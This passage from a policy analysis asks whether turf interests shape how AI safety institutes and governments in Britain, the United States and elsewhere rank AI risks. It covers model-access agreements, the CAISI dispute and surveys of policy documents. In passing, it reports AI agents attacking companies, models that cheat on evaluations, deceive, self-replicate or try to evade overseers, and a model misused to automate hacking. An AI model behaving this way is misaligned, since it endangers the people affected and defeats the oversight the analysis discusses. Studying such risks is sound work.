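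- If outsiders with nothing to gain saw the same data, they should reach about the same conclusion on the evidence reading. On the turf reading they should be noticeably less worried.

The second test may come before the first, because Parliament is already discussing who should oversee AI. The directors' advice on that question, if it becomes public, would be more revealing than another warning.

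For now, evidence seems more likely than turf to explain why the directors were worried. Their hiring, their tests and the accident in July all pointed to the same concern before the letter. Turf better explains the standing they gained from the warning, although Burnham gave them most of it.

### No power to demand a model

The letter was frank about AI in general, but it is less clear whether the institute can be as frank about a particular company, because it needs companies' permission to test their unreleased models.

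The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory powers for model access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. Because cooperation is voluntary, a company can refuse to share a model before release, refuse to disclose an incident, or release a model the institute thinks is unsafe.

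The committee praises the institute but wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide how much danger is acceptable, rather than the institute's staff. The first gap it lists is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable. In the terms of turf theory, the committee accepts the institute as an expert on the problem but denies it full ownership of the problem.

Parliament's committees show the same pattern of framing as public bodies elsewhere. The business committee argues that safety is a condition for growth because people won't adopt AI they don't trust, and it hopes Britain will export AI testing services. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had named discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy as key risks. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee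 also wanted a new oversight body for the whole AI supply chain. Each committee stayed close to its formal remit, so these differences are weak evidence of a professional habit. However, the business committee did discuss loss of control, which is not one of its usual subjects.

The institute's access had proved fragile in September, when the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It therefore depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies, which also have to deal with that government.

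Ministers have so far declined to change this. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing. He warned that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His concern covers access for customers as well as testers. The refusal also means that the institute's weakness is partly the government's choice.

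### Does dependence keep the institute quiet?

In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described their voluntary work with the institute and its American counterpart to strengthen their models' safeguards, and the developers provided deep access to their systems, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business are also partners in the Alignment Project, so the institute runs a research fund supported by a company whose models it tests.

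People also move between government and AI developers. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the Bletchley summit and later advised the prime minister on AI, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research funder. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Her complaint concerned ARIA, not the institute, but an institute tester who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

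The institute doesn't look timid in its published work, however. Staff hid the models' names in an early set of results from May 2024, but by the end of that year they were publishing results for named models. They named GPT-6 Astra in their 2026 report on unauthorised attacks in simulations. The letter in which the directors expressed doubts about every developer's safety techniques came only weeks after the institute had lost and regained its access.

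This evidence is limited because companies don't necessarily mind being told that a model is dangerously capable. A finding that a model broke into the hardest test network is bad news for society, but it can be good advertising for the developer. Companies would presumably care more about criticism of their conduct, such as a report that a developer ignored advice or was late to report an accident. Readers of the institute's publications can't tell how often it wanted to publish such criticism and decided against it.

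The institute needs nobody's permission to evaluate models that anyone can download. If its reports on the developers of these models are consistently harsher than its reports on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, after allowing for real differences in safety, then its dependence on those three companies for access is probably affecting its tone. The government could require the institute to publish, after a delay, every case in which it advised against a release, which would need no new power over companies.

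Dependence on AI companies for early access could affect which risks the institute studies, as well as its tone. Early access is its main advantage over most university researchers, so it has a reason to concentrate on dangers that show up in a model before release, such as hacking ability, and to leave aside those that appear only after millions of people have used it. This is an inference, and the institute's work on persuasion and emotional support is an exception.

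Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of AI testers and do more research on verification and on tracing the actions of AI agents. They acknowledge that helping to build an industry would go beyond the institute's remit and need a political decision. They also warn that it could stretch its staff by becoming a research funder, which it already is to some extent. Outsiders are urging the institute to expand, and its staff might be wise to reject some of their suggestions.

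### Institutes in other countries

Governments have placed their institutes within very different host organizations, which allows a rough comparison. If existing expertise shapes how organizations describe risks (premise 3), institutes with different hosts should publish different kinds of work.

| Institute | Host | Expertise nearby | Risks in published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | An IT agency under the economy ministry | Cybersecurity, IT qualifications | Toxic output, misinformation, unfairness, privacy, security |
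| Singapore | A university centre, with support from the digital ministry's media and telecoms agency | Privacy and trust technology | Failures across languages, cultural bias, data leaks by agents |
| India | The IT ministry, working through universities and other partners | Academic computer science | Deepfakes, bias, privacy |
| Canada | The industry ministry | Academic machine learning | Fake evidence in court, bias against dialects, alignment |
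| France | The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry | Cybersecurity, measurement, public computing research | Threats to national security, unreliable models |
| China | No single ministry; an association of laboratories and universities | Frontier AI research | Hacking, biological misuse, deception, self-replication |

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, represents the country in discussions with foreign institutes. That July, one of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published tests for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The UK institute works on many of the same risks. The two governments have little in common, but both bodies draw on researchers who work with frontier models. This supports premise 3, though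 the Chinese government had also mentioned loss of human control in official guidance, so the researchers weren't going against it.

Japan's institute fits this pattern less well. It is part of an agency known for cybersecurity and professional exams, but its guide to evaluating AI covers ten broad topics, including fairness and data quality. The topics follow the government's general AI guidelines for business, and about a dozen ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work. The wishes of the government bodies that direct the institute seem to have mattered more than the host agency's expertise.

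Canada is also a puzzle for premise 3. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists best known for warning about loss of control, built their careers there. The Canadian institute helps pay for alignment research through the British fund, but it has also backed projects on fake evidence in courts and on AI that works badly for speakers of some dialects. It gives much of its money to academics, who have varied interests.

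National needs explain some of the rest. Singapore has four official languages, and India has 22 in its constitution, so both countries have good reason to worry about models that work properly only in English. Neither country's largest companies build the world's most capable models, and testers there have less chance to examine them before release.

Governments also chose the hosts. A government that worries mostly about privacy will probably put its institute in a centre for privacy technology, so we can learn little about the centre's influence from the institute's later work on privacy. Britain's renaming of its institute is a better test, because the staff stayed much the same while their instructions changed. Work on bias disappeared from the official priorities but loss of control remained, which suggests that both ministers and staff had some influence.

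### The network drops the word "safety"

In November 2024, officials from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China and India were not among them. The network's first priorities were AI-generated content, foundation model testing and risk assessment for advanced AI.

Its joint tests began modestly, with members checking how well an open model from Meta answered general knowledge questions, worked in several languages and avoided making things up. A later exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Each institute led on the subject it already worked on, which is consistent with premise 3 but only weak evidence for it, because dividing the work by experience would make sense anyway.

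In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name left out "safety", which the American government had already removed from its own centre's name. The members probably made the change mainly to keep the United States involved. But the new name also describes what they had been doing, and it gives technical staff a subject that few politicians will fight over, which Littoz-Monnet would call technicalisation.

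The network's name matters less than its work. Measuring deception carefully under a name that doesn't mention safety would do more about loss of control than issuing statements about safety. But members may measure only what they all find acceptable, and never get to the dangers that only a few of them take seriously.

### Who serves the shared reference

The International AI Safety Report also began at the Bletchley summit. Independent experts write it, and about 30 countries nominate advisers to comment on the drafts. Staff at the British institute help run the report's secretariat with Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Montreal.

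The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. The second edition, a year later, no longer had separate sections on these subjects and concentrated on what it calls emerging risks from the most capable systems. It still covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, jobs and people's autonomy.

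The change closely resembles the British institute's narrowing in February 2025, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the institute influenced the report. The experts control the text, the institute does not specialise in jobs, and a report that covers everything soon becomes too long to read. Governments had also agreed in the meantime to set up the UN's scientific panel, which covers many of the subjects that the second edition cut.

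The institute's role makes neglect harder to measure, because its staff help produce the report used as the reference for judging it. If the institute's list of risks matches the report's, the institute may have its priorities right, or the same community of researchers may have drawn up both lists. The UN panel's report is a useful second reference, but Bengio co-chairs that panel too.

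## The contest over who tests frontier models in the United States

The United States set up an AI safety institute soon after Britain did, but it has fared much worse than the British one. During 2026 it lost two directors, got its third name and stopped publishing its results. Meanwhile the Commerce Department, which houses it, fought the president's security advisers over who should test the most capable models. No other fight over AI turf has left such a detailed public record. But most of what is known about events inside the government comes from anonymous sources in news reports, some of whom presumably favored one side.

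### The institute becomes CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute opened in 2024 as part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. That November it launched a taskforce called TRAINS to test how AI might affect national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects.

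The institute chaired the taskforce. Its first members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Ten Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health also joined.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The taskforce kept growing and had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

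CAISI was small but well regarded. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it had about $15 million for 2026, far less than the British institute had. Congress had provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a loan spread over two years. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. But no law defined CAISI's job or obliged companies or other agencies to listen to it.

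### The fight in the spring of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from full public release because it was so good at hacking. The same month, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, and Chris Fall replaced him. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company, so this first setback for CAISI probably had little to do with competition for turf.

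On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often gave it models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, with help from the agencies in TRAINS.

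Three days later the announcement disappeared from the website. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Washington Post attributed this to "sensitivity" from the White House.

The Post's own article, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku), followed on 11 May. It reported that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. One source called the dispute a "knife fight". The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, had proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but Commerce officials were resisting. By then, the NSA was already testing Mythos (Defense One, 2026).

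Other officials wanted as little testing as possible. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said that nobody was proposing "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on the subject, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

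### Who got what in the June order

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

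The order also assigned the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The director of NIST, which is part of Commerce, is one of the officials whom the three lead agencies must consult, but the order does not mention CAISI.

In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable differences between the May draft and the signed text. The signed text cuts the government's early access from 90 days to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14, and adds the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. The second change looks like a small concession to the losing side, although there is no public account of who asked for it.

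About a week later, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while the agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which Gizmodo summarises in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

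CAISI continued to test models, but the tests seem to have had little effect on the biggest decisions. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI's experts thus had only a marginal role in the most forceful use of government power over an AI model, even though their own department carried it out.

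### July to December

Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head as well, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

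On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Bessent is also a member, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

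Five months after Cairncross tried to place model testing in the intelligence director's office, the intelligence director was in charge of coordinating AI policy. This doesn't show that a campaign had succeeded. Clayton was still facing a Senate confirmation hearing in July, so he can't have been defending that office's turf in May. The announcement also covered only coordination and consultation, and gave the Force no testing role.

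CAISI became CAISSI that autumn, after Trump ordered the switch to "super intelligence". Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre were then asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. In November the centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August.

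### Did the agenda narrow?

The order was much narrower than the work that Commerce had been leading.

| Danger | The Commerce centre and its taskforce | The order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A named subject | The subject of the classified tests |
| Chemical and biological weapons | A named subject | Absent |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | A named subject | Absent |
| Conventional military capabilities | A named subject | Absent |
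| Loss of control | Some related research, such as on agents that cheat in evaluations | Absent |

Neither list includes discrimination or job loss, so the contest did little to change how much attention most near-term harms received relative to catastrophic risks. It had more effect on how attention was divided among the catastrophic risks.

The framework covers models based on their hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would be left out. This gap may be small for now, because the strongest models tend to be strong at many things, and one with dangerous knowledge of biology would probably also hack well enough to qualify. Government testers could then examine its knowledge of biology too, if the developer agreed. Outsiders can't tell whether testers do this, because the framework is secret.

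The order also did not cancel anything. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that its testing and research were continuing as before. The list of dangers with the president's backing, a deadline and three lead agencies narrowed, but the testers' own work may have stayed as broad as it was.

Before the order, Uren had pointed out that biological and chemical weapons are not really the NSA's expertise. He wanted intelligence agencies to take part in assessing models, but not to run the whole process. If expertise shapes how an office describes risks (premise 3), a process led by the NSA should focus mainly on hacking. However, the order is poor evidence for that premise because it assigned the NSA a task about hacking and left the agency little choice.

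Expertise doesn't explain the choice of agencies very well, either. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Treasury has an interest in protecting banks from hackers, but it isn't known for testing AI models. Bessent's standing with the president probably helped the Treasury more than its technical skills did.

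The loss of public evidence is clearer. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model, covering biology, hacking, software development and the strength of its safeguards. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, as recently as 1 May 2026, but such reports stopped in June.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official asking that CAISI be allowed to keep publishing and to work alongside the NSA. His reasons were mostly about competition with China (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and that the DeepSeek reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

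It is harder to say how much the public lost on those other dangers. CAISI's best-known reports since its renaming had been about Chinese models, and its May agreements already allowed for classified testing, so some results would have stayed secret even if Commerce had won. Secrecy has a decent justification, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker do the same. That justification is weaker for a report on whether a model tries to evade its overseers, which would be of little use to a criminal. But the instruction to CAISI seems to have covered its model reports in general.

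British testers filled part of the gap in US testing. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI might have found fewer flaws or reported them privately.

### Would Mythos have had the same effect anyway?

A simpler explanation for the order is that Mythos frightened people. A model that could find and exploit software flaws threatened banks, hospitals and the government's own networks within months. On this view, any administration would have started with hacking and turned to professional hackers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the administration had recognised how fast the models' capabilities were growing. The administration's plans departed sharply from its earlier wish to avoid guardrails,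 which suggests that something had shaken it.

The cyber director's interest in AI began before Mythos. His office was already working on an AI security framework in February, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). By then there was already evidence of the risk. Anthropic had said in November 2025 that suspected Chinese hackers used its software to automate 80–90% of an operation against about 30 organisations. Dealing with AI was also part of a cybersecurity office's job, so the early start doesn't by itself show that the office was competing for turf.

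The membership of the TRAINS taskforce is a bigger problem for the simple explanation. The NSA and CISA had been working with the Commerce centre since 2024. To deal with Mythos, the White House could have given the taskforce more money and told it to start with hacking. Instead, the order put some of the same agencies in charge and reduced the taskforce's chair to an adviser. There may have been good reasons, such as the NSA's knowledge of how foreign governments attack networks. But an urgent danger doesn't by itself require a new leader, and the people involved were openly fighting over who would lead.

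According to Gizmodo, the Journal reported that the instruction to stop publishing came amid officials' fears that models such as Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order mentions only cyberattacks. If evidence alone had set the agenda, the order would probably have mentioned biological weapons too.

The events of July offer another test of the evidence explanation. AI agents attacked real companies, which was evidence about loss of control as well as hacking. Yet *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House finished a few weeks later was for testing hacking capabilities. I'd give this limited weight, because the order's 60-day deadline fell at the start of August and left officials little time to rewrite anything. Trump has since asked a council of science advisers for a report on AI's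 risks. If that report describes loss of control as serious and the government's tests still cover only hacking, that will count further against the evidence explanation.

Britain had much the same evidence. The British institute kept testing for biological misuse and loss of control, and kept publishing. So Mythos didn't force a government to narrow its tests or hide them. But the British government also had different aims from the Trump administration, so this comparison can't separate the effects of competition for turf from those of leaders' aims.

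Industry influence explains the order's voluntary tests and short access period better than it explains the treatment of CAISI. OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened just before the order to stop publishing, and much of the industry saw it as the natural contact point for AI companies, according to KEYT. Companies weren't asking for CAISI to be pushed aside. They may have liked it for its technical skill, or because it was familiar and had no power over them.

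Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick, who fought hardest, were political appointees with access to the president, unlike the officials in most theories of bureaucracy. There is no sign that CAISI's career staff did much of the fighting. The money at stake was tiny by federal standards, so a wish for bigger budgets explains little. Commerce's resistance fits Wilson's view that agencies fight rivals who try to perform their tasks. At cabinet level, the fight seems to have been more about gaining a say over a technology that the president had begun to care about.

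Mythos best explains why the government acted in June and why it began with hacking. Competition for turf probably explains much of who got the work, and part of why the government didn't build the new programme on a broader one that already existed. The reason for the silence is the least certain, because either caution about secrets or a wish to control the message would explain it.

### Moving CAISI somewhere else

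Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of NIST, or out of the Commerce Department altogether. The argument, according to Transformer, is that Commerce exists to "create the conditions for economic growth", which could sometimes conflict with ensuring AI is safe. An official who wants American companies to sell more AI has a reason to dislike a finding that a new model is dangerous.

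The alternatives they have discussed are the departments of Energy, War (formerly Defense) and State. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, War knows about military uses, and State knows about diplomacy. If premise 3 is right, each would bring its own slant. Energy might focus more on weapons of mass destruction, and State on agreements with other countries. The War Department has a conflict of interest at least as serious as Commerce's, because it buys AI models and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow "any lawful purpose". A tester inside that department would struggle to convince anyone that it judged Anthropic's models fairly.

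In 2026, White House officials stopped the reports, while Commerce had been trying to keep the work. The growth argument is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. The British institute also belongs to a ministry that wants AI to help the economy grow, yet it publishes a good deal. A president could also silence a testing office in a different department.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million (the most House budget rules allow), and commission a study of whether to move it. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license independent organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. By July that draft had almost no chance of passing in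 the current Congress because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws, though its backers were trying to pass parts of it separately.

Putting CAISI's role into law would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the centre and might help it recruit, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone listen to it. To help with that, Congress could require the NSA and its partners to consult CAISI on dangers other than hacking, and require CAISI to publish at least a summary of every evaluation, with the dangerous details removed.

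## Is the slant systematic?

The American dispute narrowed one official list of dangers, but a single case can't show whether public bodies generally favour some AI risks over others. Several research teams have sorted hundreds of official documents by what they mention to look for a wider pattern.

### What the documents mention

*Moving beyond competition*, a policy paper by Turobov, Coyle and Harding of Cambridge's Bennett School, covers 714 documents that four international organisations published between 2016 and March 2024. About half (363) came from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 63 from the UN. The researchers used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand, and mapped which organisations shared which themes.

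Each organisation saw AI mainly through its existing mandate. The UN wrote about development and human rights, NATO about defence, the WTO about trade, and the OECD about economic policy. Loss of control was not a theme for any of the four, and the closest themes were about autonomous weapons. A 2017 OECD document did predict software that would "increasingly act as self-governing agents", but the subject did not become a theme.

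Turobov and colleagues regard the four organisations' approaches as complementary, which fairly answers the claim that specialisation is harmful in itself. But complementary approaches can still all miss the same danger. All four organisations also moved from optimism about AI towards more caution at about the same time, and shared events explain that better than four separate efforts to gain turf.

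The study is a limited test of slant. It lists themes without counting how often each risk comes up, it ends only 16 months after ChatGPT's release, and some of its WTO documents are records of meetings about cotton farming.

A larger project does count the risks covered in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, bills, standards and similar texts kept by Georgetown University's CSET. In a 2025 pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it classify more than 950 texts by the risks each one covered.

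*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses these classifications to study 684 American federal documents, the latest from January 2026. It counts how many documents mention each of 24 risks, and how many of those describe specific measures against that risk in some detail. The table shows 11 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
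|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Unreliable systems | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
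| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |

These figures don't show a simple tilt towards either near-term harms or catastrophes. Discrimination comes up more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals, but less often than cyberattacks and weapons. Damage to jobs, also a near-term harm, comes up about as rarely as AI pursuing its own goals. Computer security is the most clearly favoured subject, and the government already had specialists, rules and budgets for it.

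Hung and colleagues suggest that the gaps tend to appear where a harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it. This fits the idea that public bodies miss dangers outside everyone's speciality. The best example is interactions between AI agents, which the documents mention nine times in six years. But the subject is new and technically difficult, which could explain the neglect even without competition for turf. The documents also end six months before the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't capture any response to it.

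The documents also often discuss the government itself. For each broad group of risks, more than half of the documents covering it mention public administration, although a panel of 272 experts rated that sector less vulnerable than others to most risks. The experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents in any group mention it. Officials may write about their own use of AI because they control it. They may also have less need to write about banks, which already face many rules that never mention AI.

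### Do different institutions mention different risks?

The American figures combine bills, laws, executive orders and agency documents, so they can't show whether regulators differ from legislatures. An older study, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), did compare types of institution. It covered 200 guidelines from governments, companies, universities and other groups, most published between 2017 and 2019. It classed 47% as concerned with short-term problems such as discrimination, 2% with long-term ones such as misaligned AI, and 52% with both.

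Academic institutions wrote 66% of the long-term documents and non-profit organisations wrote 33%, but the group is too small for the difference to mean much. It made up 2% of 200 documents, which is about four, and the percentages would fit just three. The mixed group isn't very informative either, because a document could qualify by discussing job losses or the environment.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an online forum post, scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on how well they cover 29 risks, from 0 (the document ignores the risk) to 3 (it has both rules and enforcement). The average was 0.64. Companies' voluntary policies had the strongest coverage of the risks from frontier AI, and almost nothing covered economic and social risks. This is one person's scoring, but it suggests that a developer's policy and a government's law can differ a good deal in which risks they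 cover.

### Why counting mentions is a weak measure

Mentioning a risk takes an organisation almost no effort. In the American data, fewer than half of the documents that mention any given risk describe detailed measures against it. Each document also counts equally, whether it is a major executive order or a bill section about a research fellowship at the National Weather Service. Many of the bills never became law.

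AGORA mostly leaves out laws that apply to AI without naming it. This probably makes some near-term harms look more neglected than they are, because a civil-rights law from the 1960s can cover a discriminatory hiring program. Loss of control has no equivalent body of older law. Secrecy may skew the picture the other way, since classified work on weapons and hacking doesn't appear.

The results also depend on how researchers categorize the risks. The category "AI with dangerous capabilities" includes AI that can deceive people or copy itself, which many experts would treat as part of loss of control. Adding that category would raise the loss-of-control total from 38 documents to at least 123.

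Finally, the language model makes mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misinterpreted "governance failure", so that risk's high ranking is unusable. The Initiative also found that the model tends to record coverage where there is only general language about governance. Staff numbers and spending would be much better evidence of priorities, but few public bodies break these down by risk.

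### Do descriptions change the work?

Premise 4 is that an agency's description of a problem affects what people work on. The best-documented example is from Europe, where the Bletchley Declaration's language about control passed into the AI Act and then into the duties in the Code of Practice. Similarly, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), an expert report on frontier AI policy in California mentioned loss of control, and a later state law included it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

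These cases show that words can lead to duties. But governments wrote the Bletchley text, and outside experts had been warning about loss of control for years. Neither case shows an agency changing what others do by describing a danger to suit its own interests.

Britain offers a closer test. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Less than three months later, the AI Security Institute sent its letter, and Burnham announced a cabinet committee the next day. The institute's standing as an official tester may have made the difference. However, only the lawmakers had asked for a ban, and Burnham may already have decided what to say.

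Other descriptions had less effect. The UN panel's concern about loss of control barely appeared in the Geneva programme, and American testers had little say over the blocked Anthropic models. Premise 4 therefore seems to hold when someone with authority is already inclined to listen, so it is hard to separate an agency's influence from its principal's wishes.

### Scoring the predictions

The earlier predictions for five kinds of body assumed that offices describe risks in terms of their expertise. Most of them did well.

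| Body | What it emphasised | What it neglected | Main problem with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms agency (ITU) | Confirmed: access and compatible systems | Mostly confirmed, though its group on identifying AI agents comes close to loss of control | Its mandate predicts the same thing |
| Ethics and culture agency (UNESCO) | Confirmed: rights, stereotypes and culture | Confirmed so far | Its use of unrestricted money is unclear |
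| Standards committee | Confirmed: risks that companies can document | Mostly confirmed, with the American frontier AI project as a partial exception | The European committee writes what the Commission requests |
| Model-testing institute | Confirmed, but too easily | Untestable: some British staff study persuasion and emotional support, but their share of the total is unclear | Almost any harm can show up in an experiment |
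| Intelligence agency | Untestable | Partly contradicted by the Australian advice on misalignment | Secrecy, and the NSA's task came from the president |

This score is less impressive than it looks, because someone who had read only these bodies' mandates, without considering turf, would have guessed nearly as well. The prediction for testing institutes was also too loose. Britain's tests of hacking and Singapore's tests of cultural bias both fit it, even though the two institutes have quite different priorities.

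The record contains few decisions that an organisation was free to make either way, and the two clearest give conflicting evidence. Volker Türk's speech on existential risk contradicts the simple prediction for a human rights office, while the British institute's continued work on loss of control after its renaming fits the prediction for an office with specialists in the subject.

Even a perfect score would support only premise 3, because an office can describe every danger in terms of what it knows without trying to gain or defend anything. Showing that turf also matters would require evidence that the same experts describe a danger differently when their organisation stands to gain.

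### The wishes of governments

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, changed its emphasis on AI more than once in a decade. Competition between agencies can hardly explain these changes, because the G7 has no permanent secretariat. A different member hosts it each year, so it has no lasting staff with turf to protect.

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces the changes through the group's statements. From 2016 to 2018 the members mostly wrote about AI's benefits, with some attention to bias and misuse. After ChatGPT's release they set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which in 2023 produced a code of conduct advising developers to test for biological threats and for models that can copy themselves. In 2024 the members still wrote a good deal about risks as well as opportunities.

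By contrast, the leaders' 2025 *Statement on AI for Prosperity* doesn't contain the word "safety". It focuses mainly on the strain AI puts on power grids and the danger that some people will miss out on the technology. It mentions neither AI-assisted biological threats nor deepfake fraud, so the leaders dropped near-term harms as well as catastrophic ones.

Kraus attributes much of the change to the Trump administration, which opposed foreign limits on American technology companies. But the administration can't explain all of it. France supported extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election.

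The British, American and international safety bodies were all renamed in 2025. They had different hosts and rivals, so a shared political cause also explains the renaming better than turf does. African governments share a different priority. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that development dominates AI policies across the continent, and that their attention to safety is overwhelmingly about near-term concerns. This focus on development matches the UN's own.

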